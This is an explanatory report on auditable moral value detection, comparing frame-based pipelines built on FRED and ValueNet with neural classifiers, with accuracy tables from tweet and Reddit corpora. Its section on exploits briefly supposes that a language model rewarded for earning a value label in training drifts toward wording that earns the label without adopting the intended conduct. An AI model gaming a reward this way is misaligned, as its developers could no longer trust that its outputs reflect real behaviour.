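# Frame-based pipelines and end-to-end classifiers for auditable moral classification

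## What is being compared, and what would make a value judgment auditable?

Moral value detection means labelling a text with the moral values, such as care or fairness, that it expresses or describes someone as violating. Social scientists use it to study large collections of text, especially tweets, and can choose between two broad kinds of program. A frame-based pipeline parses a sentence into an explicit description of the situation it reports, then looks up which values that description evokes. An end-to-end classifier is a neural network that maps the text to a label with no required intermediate step. The pipeline leaves a record of its steps, which a person might use to check a label, correct it, or notice that someone has gamed it. Whether people can do this in practice, and how much accuracy they lose by using a pipeline, are empirical questions.

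In *Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology*, De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano (2022) ran the sentence "We are organizing a protest against dictatorship" through a frame-based pipeline. The output contained two labels, subversion and oppression, and the grounds for each. The noun "protest" triggered subversion, and the noun "dictatorship" triggered oppression. A trigger is any item that the pipeline's knowledge base links to a value. Given the same sentence, an end-to-end classifier would return a list of labels, quite possibly the same two, with a score for each but no grounds.

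*Uncovering Values* (Asprino, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2022) tested a neural model of this sort. The model scores how strongly a text implies each value word and keeps every value that scores 90% or more. For the tweet "Prayers to our brave DPD officers! We support you!" it returned care and loyalty. When the researchers added a description of the tweet's emotional tone to the input, the model returned only care, and the output included no explanation for the change.

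### Semantic frames and FrameNet

Both triggers in the dictatorship example are word senses from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, so no frame supplied a label. Pipelines of this kind use several kinds of trigger together, but frames still distinguish them from a plain word list because a frame describes a whole situation and who plays which part in it.

A semantic frame is a schematic type of situation with named roles for its participants. The linguist Charles Fillmore and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea. They held that people understand most words through the situations those words call up. The theory led to FrameNet, a database for which linguists write frames by hand, list the English words that evoke each one, and annotate example sentences.

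The introduction to FrameNet lists five roles, or frame elements, for Revenge, one of the more complex frames: Avenger, Offender, Injury, Injured_Party and Punishment. In "I'll get even with you for this!", "I" fills the Avenger role, "you" the Offender and "this" the Injury. No words fill the other two roles, though a reader knows that somebody was harmed and expects a punishment. FrameNet's *Glossary* calls this kind of omission null instantiation. When it occurs, a parser has to leave the role empty or look for its filler elsewhere in the text.

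The expression "get even", in this sense and paired with the Revenge frame, is a lexical unit. So is the noun "retaliation", which evokes the same frame. The pairing matters because common words tend to have several senses. Palmer and Sporleder (2010), in *Evaluating FrameNet-style semantic parsing*, give the example of the verb "speak", which evokes the Statement frame when a politician speaks about the labour market and the Chatting frame when a woman doesn't speak to anyone. The sense of "kill" can decide a moral label. The University of Colorado's *kill-v; 8 Senses* links the sense of causing death to FrameNet's Killing frame. It lists great pain or anguish, as when someone's shoes are killing them, as a separate sense, but a keyword list would match both.

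FrameNet groups words by the type of situation they describe, regardless of whether they express approval. *FrameNet II*, the project's manual (Ruppenhofer, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2016), puts "love" and "hate" in one frame and treats the contrast between "criticize" and "praise" as a difference of usage that does not justify separate frames. "Generous" is in a frame called Stinginess. A lookup that used only the name of the frame would therefore treat praise and blame alike. The project has a separate tag for positive and negative judgments, but by 2016 it had not applied the tag everywhere it belonged. By then the database held more than 13,000 lexical units in more than 1,000 frames, but its coverage of ordinary English still had gaps.

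"Framing" has two other uses that are largely unrelated to the one here. In politics, it means the choice of terms in which a speaker presents an issue. Johnson and Goldwasser (2018), in *Classification of Moral Foundations in Microblog Political Discourse*, describe "policy frames" as a means by which politicians bias the public towards their own stance. In work on language models, it means the way a user presents a request, for instance as a scene in a novel. The Revenge frame, by contrast, is a database entry that stays the same regardless of who is speaking or what they want from the audience. The literatures do overlap, because researchers often analyse political framing with the same psychological theory that supplies the value labels here, according to *Identifying Morality Frames in Political Tweets using Relational Learning*.

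### The labels, the corpora and the score

That theory is Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed. It holds that people everywhere share a small set of moral intuitions, but cultures differ in what they count as an instance of each. Each foundation pairs a value with its violation. The first five rows below follow the definitions in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020); the sixth follows Asprino and colleagues.

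| Value / violation | What the pair covers |
|---|---|
| Care / harm | Caring for others; not harming them |
| Fairness / cheating | Fairness and equality; not cheating or exploiting others |
| Loyalty / betrayal | Putting one's own group first; not betraying or abandoning it |
| Authority / subversion | Submitting to authority and tradition; not subverting them |
| Purity / degradation | Keeping sacred things pure, such as the body or a relic; not contaminating them |
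| Liberty / oppression | The desire for freedom; the feeling of oppression when someone denies it |

The two halves of a pair are separate labels because a complaint about harm may not express care. One text can carry several labels. Liberty and oppression are a later addition to the theory, and the Twitter corpus does not include them, so it cannot be used to score the "oppression" label from the opening example.

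The corpus contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet with one or more of ten values and violations, or as nonmoral. The annotators were thirteen undergraduates, ten of whom placed themselves on the liberal side of the political scale. Moral language is too rare for a random sample, so for each topic Hoover and colleagues used a word-similarity measure to pick the 500 tweets that scored highest on each value or violation, then added 500 with scores near zero. The proportions in the corpus therefore do not show how often people moralise on Twitter.

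The other widely used corpus, the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, has 16,123 comments from 12 subreddits. Again, at least three trained annotators labeled each comment. The corpus has eight categories and follows a revised version of the theory that splits fairness into equality and proportionality, so scores on the two corpora do not correspond label for label.

Annotators disagree, so researchers who want a single answer key have to combine their judgments. They usually do this by majority vote, keeping a label if at least half of a text's annotators chose it, so ties count. Asprino and colleagues give the example of the tweet "I have no respect for the home run king", which two annotators marked as subversion and two as nonmoral. The rule gives the tweet both labels, though none of the four may have thought both applied. This combination made no sense for a frame-based detector, which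 returns "non-moral" only when it finds no value at all, so the researchers removed the nonmoral label from such tweets and ran their test again. Ties are common when a text has an even number of annotators, accounting for 61% of the labels on such texts among the election tweets.

Hoover and colleagues also measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely. With all labels pooled, kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.38 depending on the topic. Rare labels lower kappa, and after correcting for this, the researchers consider agreement on individual values reasonably high. They had also told annotators not to put agreement ahead of their own judgment. The answer key summarises differing opinions, so a program that disagrees with it has not necessarily misread the text.

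Researchers score a program against the key one label at a time. Suppose that 20 tweets out of 100 carry the label harm in the key. A detector assigns harm to 25 tweets, and 15 of those are among the 20. Its precision, the share of assigned labels that are right, is 15/25 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of right labels that it found, is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = (2 × 0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

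Plain accuracy would be misleading here, since a program that never assigned harm would be right about 80 tweets. F1 can also hide differences between detectors. A detector that assigned harm to 40 tweets and caught all 20 real cases would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and the same F1 of 0.67, yet an auditor who had to read every flagged tweet would find the two detectors very different to work with. Overall scores also depend on how the labels are weighted. Asprino and colleagues weight each label by how often it occurs, so "nonmoral", which covers nearly half of the Twitter corpus, counts for far more than purity does.

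### Detecting a value and judging an act

None of these labels is a judgment of whether a text's author is right or the act it describes is permissible. The coding guide in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a collection of Chinese social media posts, defines the annotator's task as determining which categories of moral values, if any, are relevant to a document. In the protest sentence, "oppression" is a fair label although the speaker opposes oppression, and "subversion" applies to a protest that many readers would admire.

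De Giorgis and colleagues build this distinction into ValueNet, the knowledge base behind their pipeline. It has one category for recognising that a value is present, another for an agent's commitment to a value, and a third for appraising a situation in light of a value. They illustrate the distinction with two gallery visitors looking at a painting of Pietro Micca, an Italian patriot who died blowing up a tunnel to keep enemy soldiers out. One visitor is proud of him and thinks of the liberty of Italy. The other sees the harm done to Micca and thinks it is useless to sacrifice oneself for any country. A detector can identify that liberty and harm are both at stake, but it cannot decide between the visitors.

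Frames don't close that gap. The Killing frame has a role for an inanimate cause of death. PreMOn's online copy of that role's entry, *Cause*, gives the example of a rockslide that killed nearly half of a group of climbers. One could defend a harm label for that sentence, even though nobody is to blame.

Both systems that Asprino and colleagues compared detect values, and so do the classifiers that Hoover and colleagues trained on their corpus of tweets. Delphi, a neural model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, instead judges acts that users describe, giving verdicts such as "it's wrong". General-purpose language models can do either task, depending on the prompt. Engineers can also build a hybrid pipeline for either task, in which a neural model extracts structure from the text and a symbolic component decides from that structure. Evidence about one task does not automatically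 carry over to the other, because a program might find every value in a text and still have no way of weighing them.

### Four properties of an auditable label

Asprino and colleagues call their frame-based detector fully explainable because it keeps track of the triggers behind each label. That record is a reasonable start, but an auditor needs more. Breaking "auditable" down into testable properties makes it easier to argue about.

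In one of their examples, a tweet deplores anti-Islam bigotry after the Paris attacks and adds that ISIS murders more Muslims than anyone else. The labels in the answer key are cheating and harm. The detector returned both, plus purity.

First, the system should show an auditor the frames, triggers and rules that led to any label. The detector does this well. Its trace for the tweet lists the frames Offenses and Killing, the noun "murder", and entries for "Bigotry" and "Muslim" from DBpedia, a database that volunteers extract from Wikipedia. The "Muslim" entry is the purity trigger because the knowledge base classifies religious life under purity.

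The trace must also be faithful, meaning that it accurately records what the system computed, whether or not the label is right. A classifier could give the right label with a plausible explanation that has no connection to how it reached that label. An engineer can test the trace by cutting the link between "Muslim" and purity and rerunning the tweet. The purity label should disappear, and if it stays, the trace left something out.

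The program in Kobbe's (2023) *Automatic Generation of Structured Explanations for Arguments from Consequences* produces explanations that are faithful by design, although it detects whether an argument is for or against something, not which values it expresses. It reduces an argument to a triple such as "dietary supplements, can lead to, kidney stones", with a plus or minus sign on the effect and on its object, and works out the stance from the signs. The explanation consists of the same triple and signs that the program uses to compute the stance. Neural models are more accurate, as Kobbe acknowledges, but offer no such explanation. A frame-based value detector has this kind of faithfulness at the lookup stage, but it relies on an earlier parsing stage that is partly statistical, where the trace records which sense the parser chose but not why.

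The third property is whether a reviewer who has the text, the label and the trace can point to the faulty step, since even a faithful trace is of little use if nobody can follow it. Researchers can measure this by planting faults and recording how many of them reviewers find, and how fast. In the purity example, a reviewer could find the step at once and still not know whether to call it a fault. The program identified the word "Muslims" correctly, but the link to purity may be too broad, or the annotators may have had a higher threshold for purity than the one in the knowledge base. The second possibility is closer to how Asprino and colleagues explain the mismatch.

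The last criterion is repair without side effects. Deleting the link would fix this tweet, but it might also remove the purity label from a tweet about Muslims fasting during Ramadan, where the label belongs. An engineer can check for this by running the pipeline on a whole corpus before and after the change and counting the labels that got worse. The same test works for an end-to-end classifier, where a repair usually means further training and it is hard to predict which other labels will change.

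### What counts as an exploit

A writer exploits a classifier by deliberately getting a label for a text that lacks the property the label stands for. The writer may want a flattering label, or may want "non-moral". Asprino and colleagues' detector returns "non-moral" whenever it finds no trigger, so a writer could get that label for a text about harm by describing a beating in words that the knowledge base lacks. An end-to-end classifier has no list of triggers to avoid, but a writer with access to its scores can keep rewording the text until the harm score drops below the threshold.

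Whether a detector has been exploited depends on what its label is taken to mean. If a company writes "we care deeply about your safety" and the detector returns the label "care", the label is correct, because the text expresses that value, sincerely or not. The company exploits the detector when it writes the sentence for a reader who then takes the label as a verdict that the company behaved well. A similar problem can arise without any intent to deceive. If developers reward a language model during training whenever its output earns a particular value label, the model can drift towards wording that earns the label, whether or not it also adopts the conduct the developers hoped to encourage.

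## How does a frame-based pipeline turn a sentence into a value label?

The detector that Asprino and colleagues tested first uses a program called FRED to parse the sentence into a graph, whose nodes represent events, people, things and the database entries that match them. The detector then looks up each of those entries in a knowledge base of triggers and collects the values it finds there. This lookup is simple, and the label depends mostly on how FRED parses the sentence and which triggers the researchers have listed.

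### From sentence to graph

FRED is itself a chain of programs. *Semantic Web Machine Reading with FRED* (Gangemi, Presutti and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the chain with the sentence "People love movies". A parser works out the grammatical structure. A second program, Boxer, turns that structure into a logical formula, which means that there is an event of loving, some people do the loving, and some movies are what they love. FRED then rewrites the formula as a graph, in which the event is a node with labelled links to one node for the people and another for the movies.

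FRED also links these nodes to outside databases. It can match the loving event to an entry in VerbNet, which groups English verbs by meaning and grammar, or to a FrameNet frame called Experiencer_focus. It assigns WordNet senses to words and DBpedia entries to names, so the name in a book "by Charlie Mingus" links to the jazz musician's entry. Moral labelling depends on these links because the detector looks up only the nodes that come from outside databases (De Giorgis, 2023, *Ethics in the Flesh*).

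Some of the links are wrong. The Mingus graph classes Mingus as a musical group, an error that FRED inherits from the data it links to. Boxer labels Valentina as a place in "Valentina is a researcher". Its labels for names are so unreliable that FRED ignores them and uses outside databases where it can.

FRED handles negation cautiously. "John did not go to school by car" could mean that John stayed at home or that he went on foot. Gangemi and colleagues think that no program can tell which without context, so FRED marks the event of going as false and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. A program that uses the graph can then interpret the mark or ignore it.

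Sometimes FRED returns no graph. De Giorgis and Gangemi (2023), in *That's All Folks*, gave it 1,000 items from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus and got 944 graphs. They suspect that the failures were due to irregular syntax, very short sentences, abbreviations such as "imho" and character encoding. A graph can also be incomplete. Asprino and colleagues report that FRED's rules about which parts of a sentence are salient may drop the frame or word sense of a word such as an adjective in a subordinate clause. If that adjective was the only trigger in the tweet, the pipeline outputs "non-moral", the same label it gives a tweet with no moral content.

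### From graph to values

Different groups built FrameNet, WordNet, VerbNet and DBpedia for different purposes, and an entry in one does not automatically lead to its counterpart in another. Framester connects them in a knowledge graph, a large network of entries joined by labelled links. In *Framester*, Gangemi, Alam and colleagues say they built it because FrameNet had limited coverage and linguistic resources were poorly connected. FrameNet and WordNet form its core, which links to the other databases.

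Framester treats a WordNet sense as a narrow frame that can fall under a broader one from FrameNet. For example, a sense of "gamble" falls under one of FrameNet's frames for risk. This gives the detector a much larger vocabulary than FrameNet's, but that vocabulary comes from fixed versions of the source databases. Nuzzolese (2017), which announced Framester 3.0, listed FrameNet 1.5, WordNet 3.0 and VerbNet 3.1 among its contents. Six years later, De Giorgis still used WordNet 3.0, although version 3.1 was available.

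ValueNet, the layer of Framester that deals with values, treats each value as a frame, so harm is a type of situation and any situation that fits the Killing frame is a case of it. The detector relies on ValueNet's long list of links from database entries to values. It sends one query for each relevant node, and when a query finds a link, the detector adds a statement to the graph recording which node triggered which value. The finished file contains FRED's whole graph with the values attached, which is the trace an auditor would read.

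De Giorgis shows the result for the sentence "Police brutality is a threat to people's trust in institutions." The DBpedia entry for police brutality triggers harm, and the entry for institutions triggers authority. The noun "trust", in its first WordNet sense, triggers loyalty. None of the labels comes from a FrameNet frame. A reader can trace each label to a word or phrase and see from the graph that the brutality threatens the trust.

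### The decision rule

The rule is short enough to write as a formula. Let N(s) be the set of database entries in FRED's graph for a sentence s, and let V(n) be the set of values that ValueNet links to an entry n. The label set L(s) is the union of these values over all the entries:

L(s) = ⋃ V(n), for every n in N(s)

If L(s) is empty, the output is "non-moral". The pipeline uses no weights or threshold, so one trigger is enough to assign a label, and more triggers for the same value don't change the output.

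Because the pipeline takes the union of labels, adding words to a sentence may add labels but cannot remove any except "non-moral", provided that the new words do not change how FRED parses the old ones. Long texts will therefore tend to get more labels than short ones, regardless of topic.

The rule also ignores how the entries relate to each other, including their roles, which were a large part of the reason for using frames instead of a word list. "The guard killed the prisoner" and "The prisoner killed the guard" contain the same entries, so they get the same labels, even if FRED assigns the roles correctly in both. "The guard did not kill the prisoner" also gets the label harm, because FRED marks the killing as false but keeps the Killing frame in the graph. This makes more sense for detecting which values a sentence is about than for judging conduct, since a sentence that denies a killing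 is still about harm.

The labels leave out much of what the graph records, as a longer example from De Giorgis shows: "If governments act against democracy we must protest and even fight to defend freedom." Here "governments" triggers authority, "democracy" fairness, "protest" subversion and "freedom" liberty. A frame for defending triggers care, and a frame for hostile encounters triggers harm, so the sentence gets six of the theory's twelve labels. A researcher who exports only these labels loses the graph's record that the governments act against democracy and that the people who protest are the same people who fight and defend.

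De Giorgis counts the long list as an advantage. He describes the program as an analyser of value situations, not merely a classifier. He also points out that the guidelines for the Twitter and Reddit corpora are unclear about whether annotators should mark every value in a text or only the most prominent. If annotators mark only the most prominent, some of the detector's apparent errors arise because it and the annotators were doing different tasks.

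That defence gets weaker as the trigger lists grow. De Giorgis and Gangemi extended the detector with more than 300 everyday "folk values", such as punctuality and fitness, and ran it on their 944 Reddit graphs, which represent 306 distinct sentences because several people had annotated each one. It found at least one folk value in 855 graphs (91%), while the annotators had assigned a specific moral foundation in only 228. Folk values and moral foundations are different categories, so the gap is not an error rate. Still, a detector that finds a value in so many graphs is of very little use for identifying which comments are about morality.

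Asprino and colleagues' detector had an overall F1 of 0.44. For future work, they suggest scoring a value by its number of triggers, giving some kinds of trigger more weight than others, or treating the negation of a violation as a commitment to the matching value.

### How the researchers built the trigger lists

Someone has to decide that an entry such as Killing belongs with harm. Doing this one entry at a time would take far too long, so De Giorgis uses a semi-automatic workflow called QUOKKA ("Querying Ontological resources and Knowledge bases for Knowledge Augmentation"). It starts from a few seed words and follows Framester's links to related entries. De Giorgis and Gangemi explain it with "risk", one of the folk values they scraped mainly from seven web pages. The steps for a moral foundation are much the same.

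| Step | Result for "risk" | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a seed word | "risk", which two of the online lists name as a value | Researchers |
| Find candidate frames | RiskySituation, RunRisk, BeingAtRisk, Daring, Endangering | Query |
| Select frames | The candidates that fit the value | Researchers |
| Expand to word senses | Among others, senses of the verbs "risk", "gamble" and "venture" | Query |
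| Expand to verbs | The matching VerbNet entries for those three verbs | Query |
| Expand to concepts and entities | DBpedia's entry for risk; dictionary entries such as "risky" and "risktaker" | Query |

The search for frames uses the bare word without specifying a sense, so it returns frames for every sense, and a person has to discard the irrelevant ones. The pipeline then expands to word senses on the principle that if an entry evokes a frame, and the frame triggers a value, the entry should trigger the value too. A separate query finds the concepts and entities. It looks up the seed word in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and goes from there to DBpedia.

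The workflow does not require anyone to check the automatic results by hand, though De Giorgis and Gangemi note that doing so could improve them. It filters links using Framester's reliability scores, which run from 1 to 5. De Giorgis recommends using only links that score 4 or more, because errors can build up over several rounds of matching between databases.

A filter on links won't catch a shift in meaning across the chain. The web lists describe risk as a willingness to follow one's gut in the hope of a large payoff. In the Reddit experiment, the detector assigned this value to a comment that called the theft and exposure of a politician's data "dangerous". Every link in the chain is reasonable, since the word evokes a risky situation, but the writer was warning against a danger rather than expressing a willingness to take risks.

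Each manual choice can add many entries. De Giorgis accepted three frames for Power, a value from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. These included Prohibiting, on the reasoning that nobody can prohibit anything without some power. The finished list for Power contained 1,195 WordNet senses and 96 VerbNet verbs. A reviewer who thought Prohibiting was a mistake would have to remove the frame and then find and remove the senses it had added.

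For the moral foundations, the seeds come from the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0, a word list psychologists compiled for the theory. Much of the moral judgment in the detector therefore comes from them. For example, the dictionary lists "revenge" as a fairness word, and De Giorgis accepted FrameNet's Revenge frame as a fairness trigger because revenge implies a twisted idea of fairness, an eye for an eye. The threat "I'll get even with you for this!" should get the label fairness, so long as FRED recognises the frame. That label is defensible as a description of what the speaker has in mind, but a reader who took it as praise would be badly misled.

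The lists differ enormously in size. These are some of the counts that De Giorgis gives, where purity appears under its other name, sanctity:

| Value or violation | FrameNet frames | WordNet senses | VerbNet verbs | DBpedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 12 | 4,978 | 97 | 38 |
| Harm | 21 | 2,211 | 501 | 61 |
| Purity | 7 | 498 | 22 | 85 |
| Cheating | 9 | 458 | 50 | 28 |
| Liberty | 0 | 32 | 0 | 11 |
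| Betrayal | 0 | 27 | 0 | 5 |

One trigger is enough to assign a value, so a value with thousands of triggers has many more chances to be detected than one with a few dozen. List length could therefore explain part of the difference in how often two values are detected in a body of text. This does not mean the detector assigns authority too often, since many of its trigger senses may be rare.

The workflow found no suitable frame for liberty or betrayal, so the frame-based detector relies on a list of word senses and entities for those two labels. Yet De Giorgis and Gangemi, writing in the same year, report a case in which a frame for revealing secrets triggered the betrayal label. Either the lists changed between the two experiments or one of the reports is mistaken. To reproduce a label, an auditor would need to know which version of the list produced it.

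### The tweet about the Paris attacks

The tweet about the Paris attacks illustrates most of the pipeline. The detector labelled it harm, cheating and purity, but the annotators did not label it purity. Asprino and colleagues attribute the purity label to the entry for "Muslim" but do not say which of the other four triggers (Killing, Offenses, "murder" and bigotry) produced harm and which produced cheating.

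Most of the pairing is easy to reconstruct. Killing is the standard example of a harm trigger in De Giorgis, and "murder" clearly belongs with it. Bigotry looks like the source of cheating, which is a surprising match in ordinary English. The explanation lies in the seeds, since the dictionary lists "bigot" and "racism" among the violations of fairness, and the theory's name for that category is cheating. De Giorgis himself considers the name a poor fit and would prefer something like "not fairness". The frame Offenses, which covers crimes, could support either label. Applying the rule gives:

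V(Killing) ∪ V(murder) ∪ V(Bigotry) ∪ V(Offenses) ∪ V(Muslim) = {harm, cheating, purity}

Both grounds for Harm here probably come from the one word "murder" and so are not independent. If FRED had misread that word, both could have been lost. This is also a problem for the proposal to score values by counting triggers, since one word can be counted twice, as a sense and as a frame.

The Purity label comes from the "Muslim" entry alone, which is enough under the union rule. "My Muslim neighbour lent me a ladder" would get the same label if FRED linked the word to the same entry. In the tweet, Muslims are the victims of murder, and the writer says nothing about their religious practice. A rule based on roles could take into account that Muslims are the victims, because the Killing frame has a role for the victim.

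It is also possible that nobody considered the link individually. QUOKKA gets DBpedia entries through ConceptNet, and its workflow does not require a manual check on that route. The trace correctly shows that the purity label came from the link, but it does not record whether a person approved the link or a query produced it.

### Which steps are rules and which are statistical

The lookup and the union are strictly rule-based. Given the same graph and trigger list, they always return the same labels, and a reader could work out the labels by hand. Some of FRED's own steps are also rule-based, such as those that turn Boxer's formulas into graphs.

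But FRED as a whole combines statistical and rule-based components, as Asprino and colleagues acknowledge, so the pipeline is not entirely symbolic. Parsing a sentence, choosing a word sense and linking a name to an entry all involve picking one of several candidates, and programs commonly do this by estimating which is most likely.

The union rule does not weight entries by FRED's confidence. An entry that FRED selected by a narrow margin counts as much as an unambiguous one, and either can produce a label by itself.

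## How accurate are frame-based detectors next to neural classifiers?

Only one published test seems to have compared a frame-based detector and a neural model on the same texts, and their scores were almost equal. Asprino and colleagues ran both on 6,075 tweets from the Twitter corpus. The frame-based detector had an overall F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.45 for the best version of the neural model and 0.27 for random guessing. Both detectors' scores are low, and more than half of each comes from the label "non-moral".

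### The test on tweets

The neural model was BART-large, a language model already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Asprino and colleagues used it for zero-shot classification, meaning it saw no labelled examples of the task. The best version pooled the labels it gave with and without the description of a tweet's emotional tone. The frame-based detector wasn't trained on labelled tweets either, so neither program could learn how these annotators used the labels. The researchers tested only part of the corpus because FRED is slow and because they wanted to keep the rest for training a supervised classifier later.

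| Label | Random F1 | Best neural F1 | Frame-based F1 | Frame-based precision | Frame-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Harm | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Fairness | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Cheating | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Loyalty | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Betrayal | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
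| Authority | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Subversion | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Purity | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Degradation | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Non-moral | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The frame-based detector's overall score of 0.44 is a frequency-weighted average of label scores that range from 0.11 for authority to 0.65 for "non-moral". The weights can be estimated from the random baseline, because a random guesser's precision on a label is roughly the share of tweets that carry it. About 44% of the tweets carry "non-moral". Without that label, the overall scores fall to about 0.32 for the frame-based detector, 0.35 for the neural model and 0.11 for random guessing. "Non-moral" is also easy to score well on, since a program that gave it to every tweet would have an F1 of 0.61 on it, not far below the detector's 0.65.

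Asprino and colleagues suggest that broad concepts such as harm are easier to detect than opaque ones such as purity. That fits some of the results in the table but not those for fairness, which was the neural model's best moral label and one of the detector's worst. The tweets evidently contained enough signs of fairness for the neural model to detect it, so the detector's poor result probably comes from its trigger list or FRED's parsing.

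The detector found 8% of the authority tweets and 70% of the harm tweets. De Giorgis's later trigger list has more than twice as many word senses for authority as for harm. If the detector's 2022 list was similar, the additional word senses for authority did not help much.

On these tweets the detector more often assigned too few labels than too many, although the union rule might be expected to produce too many. When it labeled a tweet as cheating it was right three times in four, but it missed 72% of the tweets that should have had that label. Its precision and recall on "non-moral" imply that it gave that label to a little over half of the tweets, and that about four in ten of those labels were wrong. Asprino and colleagues think the fragmented syntax of tweets may be part of the reason, since FRED has trouble building graphs from it.

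### Classifiers with training

No one seems to have run the supervised comparison that Asprino and colleagues had in mind. The nearest substitute is in *Learning Moral Diversity*, where Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) BERT, an older and fairly small language model, on labelled tweets from the same corpus. They kept the two halves of each foundation separate, so their scores cover the same ten moral labels as the frame-based detector's. BERT scored higher on all ten. The gap was smallest for harm (0.55 against 0.50) and largest for fairness (0.59 against 0.13), and the unweighted average was 0.47 against 0.27.

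The two tests used different tweets. Ren and colleagues also scored BERT against each annotator's own labels, whereas Asprino and colleagues used a majority vote. Scoring against individuals should make the task harder, because a model that gives one answer per tweet must be wrong for at least one annotator whenever they disagree. These differences are therefore unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

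Most other recent studies merge each value with its violation, so a program is marked correct for answering "care" when the text is about harm. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) compared a fine-tuned DeBERTa model with several general-purpose language models that were given only a prompt. The table gives F1 scores for Twitter first and Reddit second.

| Foundation | DeBERTa, trained on the same corpus | DeBERTa, trained on the other corpus | Claude Sonnet 4, prompt only |
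|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.61 |
| Fairness | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.52 |
| Loyalty | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.39 | 0.43 / 0.40 |
| Authority | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.42 |
| Purity | 0.67 / 0.44 | 0.51 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.33 |

The newest scores are similar. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) report an F1 of 0.77 on Twitter and 0.66 on Reddit for Mformer, a set of fine-tuned classifiers. Their own system, CHARM, scored 0.72 on Twitter and about 0.7 on Reddit. It used less than a third of the training data from those corpora, plus a smaller set of tweets with richer annotation. A prompting method called MoVa scored 0.57 on Twitter and 0.48 on Reddit, and an open Qwen model scored 0.47 and 0.40.

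Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and much stronger models have followed, so its results probably understate what a current model could do. Scores for prompted models also depend on the prompt. When Skórski and Landowska used a more elaborate one, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 6% of the Twitter corpus's moral tweets instead of 15%, but it also labeled 60% of the non-moral tweets as moral, up from 33%. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which is about detecting moralizing speech, an ensemble of models scored an F1 of 0.54 with a basic prompt and 0.76 with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

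There seems to be no newer score for a purely frame-based detector on either corpus. Some of the people who built the 2022 detector have since tested language models instead. In *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 did best of six models, though Skórski and Landowska object that the study left out ambiguous texts, which are harder to classify. Work on other theories of value can't replace the missing score. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), for example, uses Schwartz's 19 values, and a detector's score on those labels is little evidence of how well it detects moral foundations.

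Even fine-tuned classifiers vary in accuracy by foundation, and some researchers choose not to use them to label individual foundations. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of Reddit discussions about social groups, includes labels from a classifier trained on the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. These labels show only whether moral content is present, partly because published performance varies so much across foundations.

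### New topics and new platforms

Asprino and colleagues present their frame-based detector as independent of any domain, and with no training data it has nothing to overfit. This is a reasonable argument for frames, because trained classifiers get worse on unfamiliar text. When Skórski and Landowska trained DeBERTa on the other corpus, its average over the five foundations on Twitter fell from 0.74 to 0.60, only a little ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. In Fu and Rizoiu's tests, Mformer dropped from 0.77 on tweets to between 0.43 and 0.52 on four other English collections. On one of these, a set of 132 short scenarios written by psychologists, the Qwen model scored 0.79 with no training on the task, against 0.52 for Mformer.

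In *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024) tested the effect of a change of topic within Reddit. They divided the Reddit corpus into everyday moral life, US politics and French politics, then trained a RoBERTa model on one part and tested it on the other two. They also tested two zero-shot models, GPT-3 and a RoBERTa version of Asprino and colleagues' method.

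| Test topic | RoBERTa trained on another topic | GPT-3, zero-shot | Smaller zero-shot model | "Non-moral" for every comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral life | 0.71 and 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | about 0.48 |
| US politics | 0.65 and 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.58 | about 0.50 |
| French politics | 0.65 and 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 | about 0.65 |

The last column isn't in the study but was calculated from its label counts. It shows why these scores can't be compared with the 0.44 for tweets. About 60% of the labels for everyday life and more than 70% for French politics are "non-moral", so a program that gave every post that label would score 0.48 or more on Reddit, but only about 0.23 on the tweets. On French politics, the RoBERTa model trained on everyday life did no better than such a program.

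Other choices also made the Reddit task easier. Bulla and colleagues predicted five foundations, while Asprino and colleagues predicted ten separate values and violations. Bulla and colleagues also left out low-confidence annotations and comments that only one person had labelled. Even so, the scores for individual foundations were poor. RoBERTa's F1 for authority ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, depending on the training and test topics, and GPT-3's ranged from 0.16 to 0.21.

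So training helps less on a new topic, but usually still helps. Asprino and colleagues pooled all the topics in their results, so it is unknown whether a frame-based detector would hold up better. FRED has trouble with Twitter syntax, which suggests that it is also sensitive to the kind of text, even without training data to overfit.

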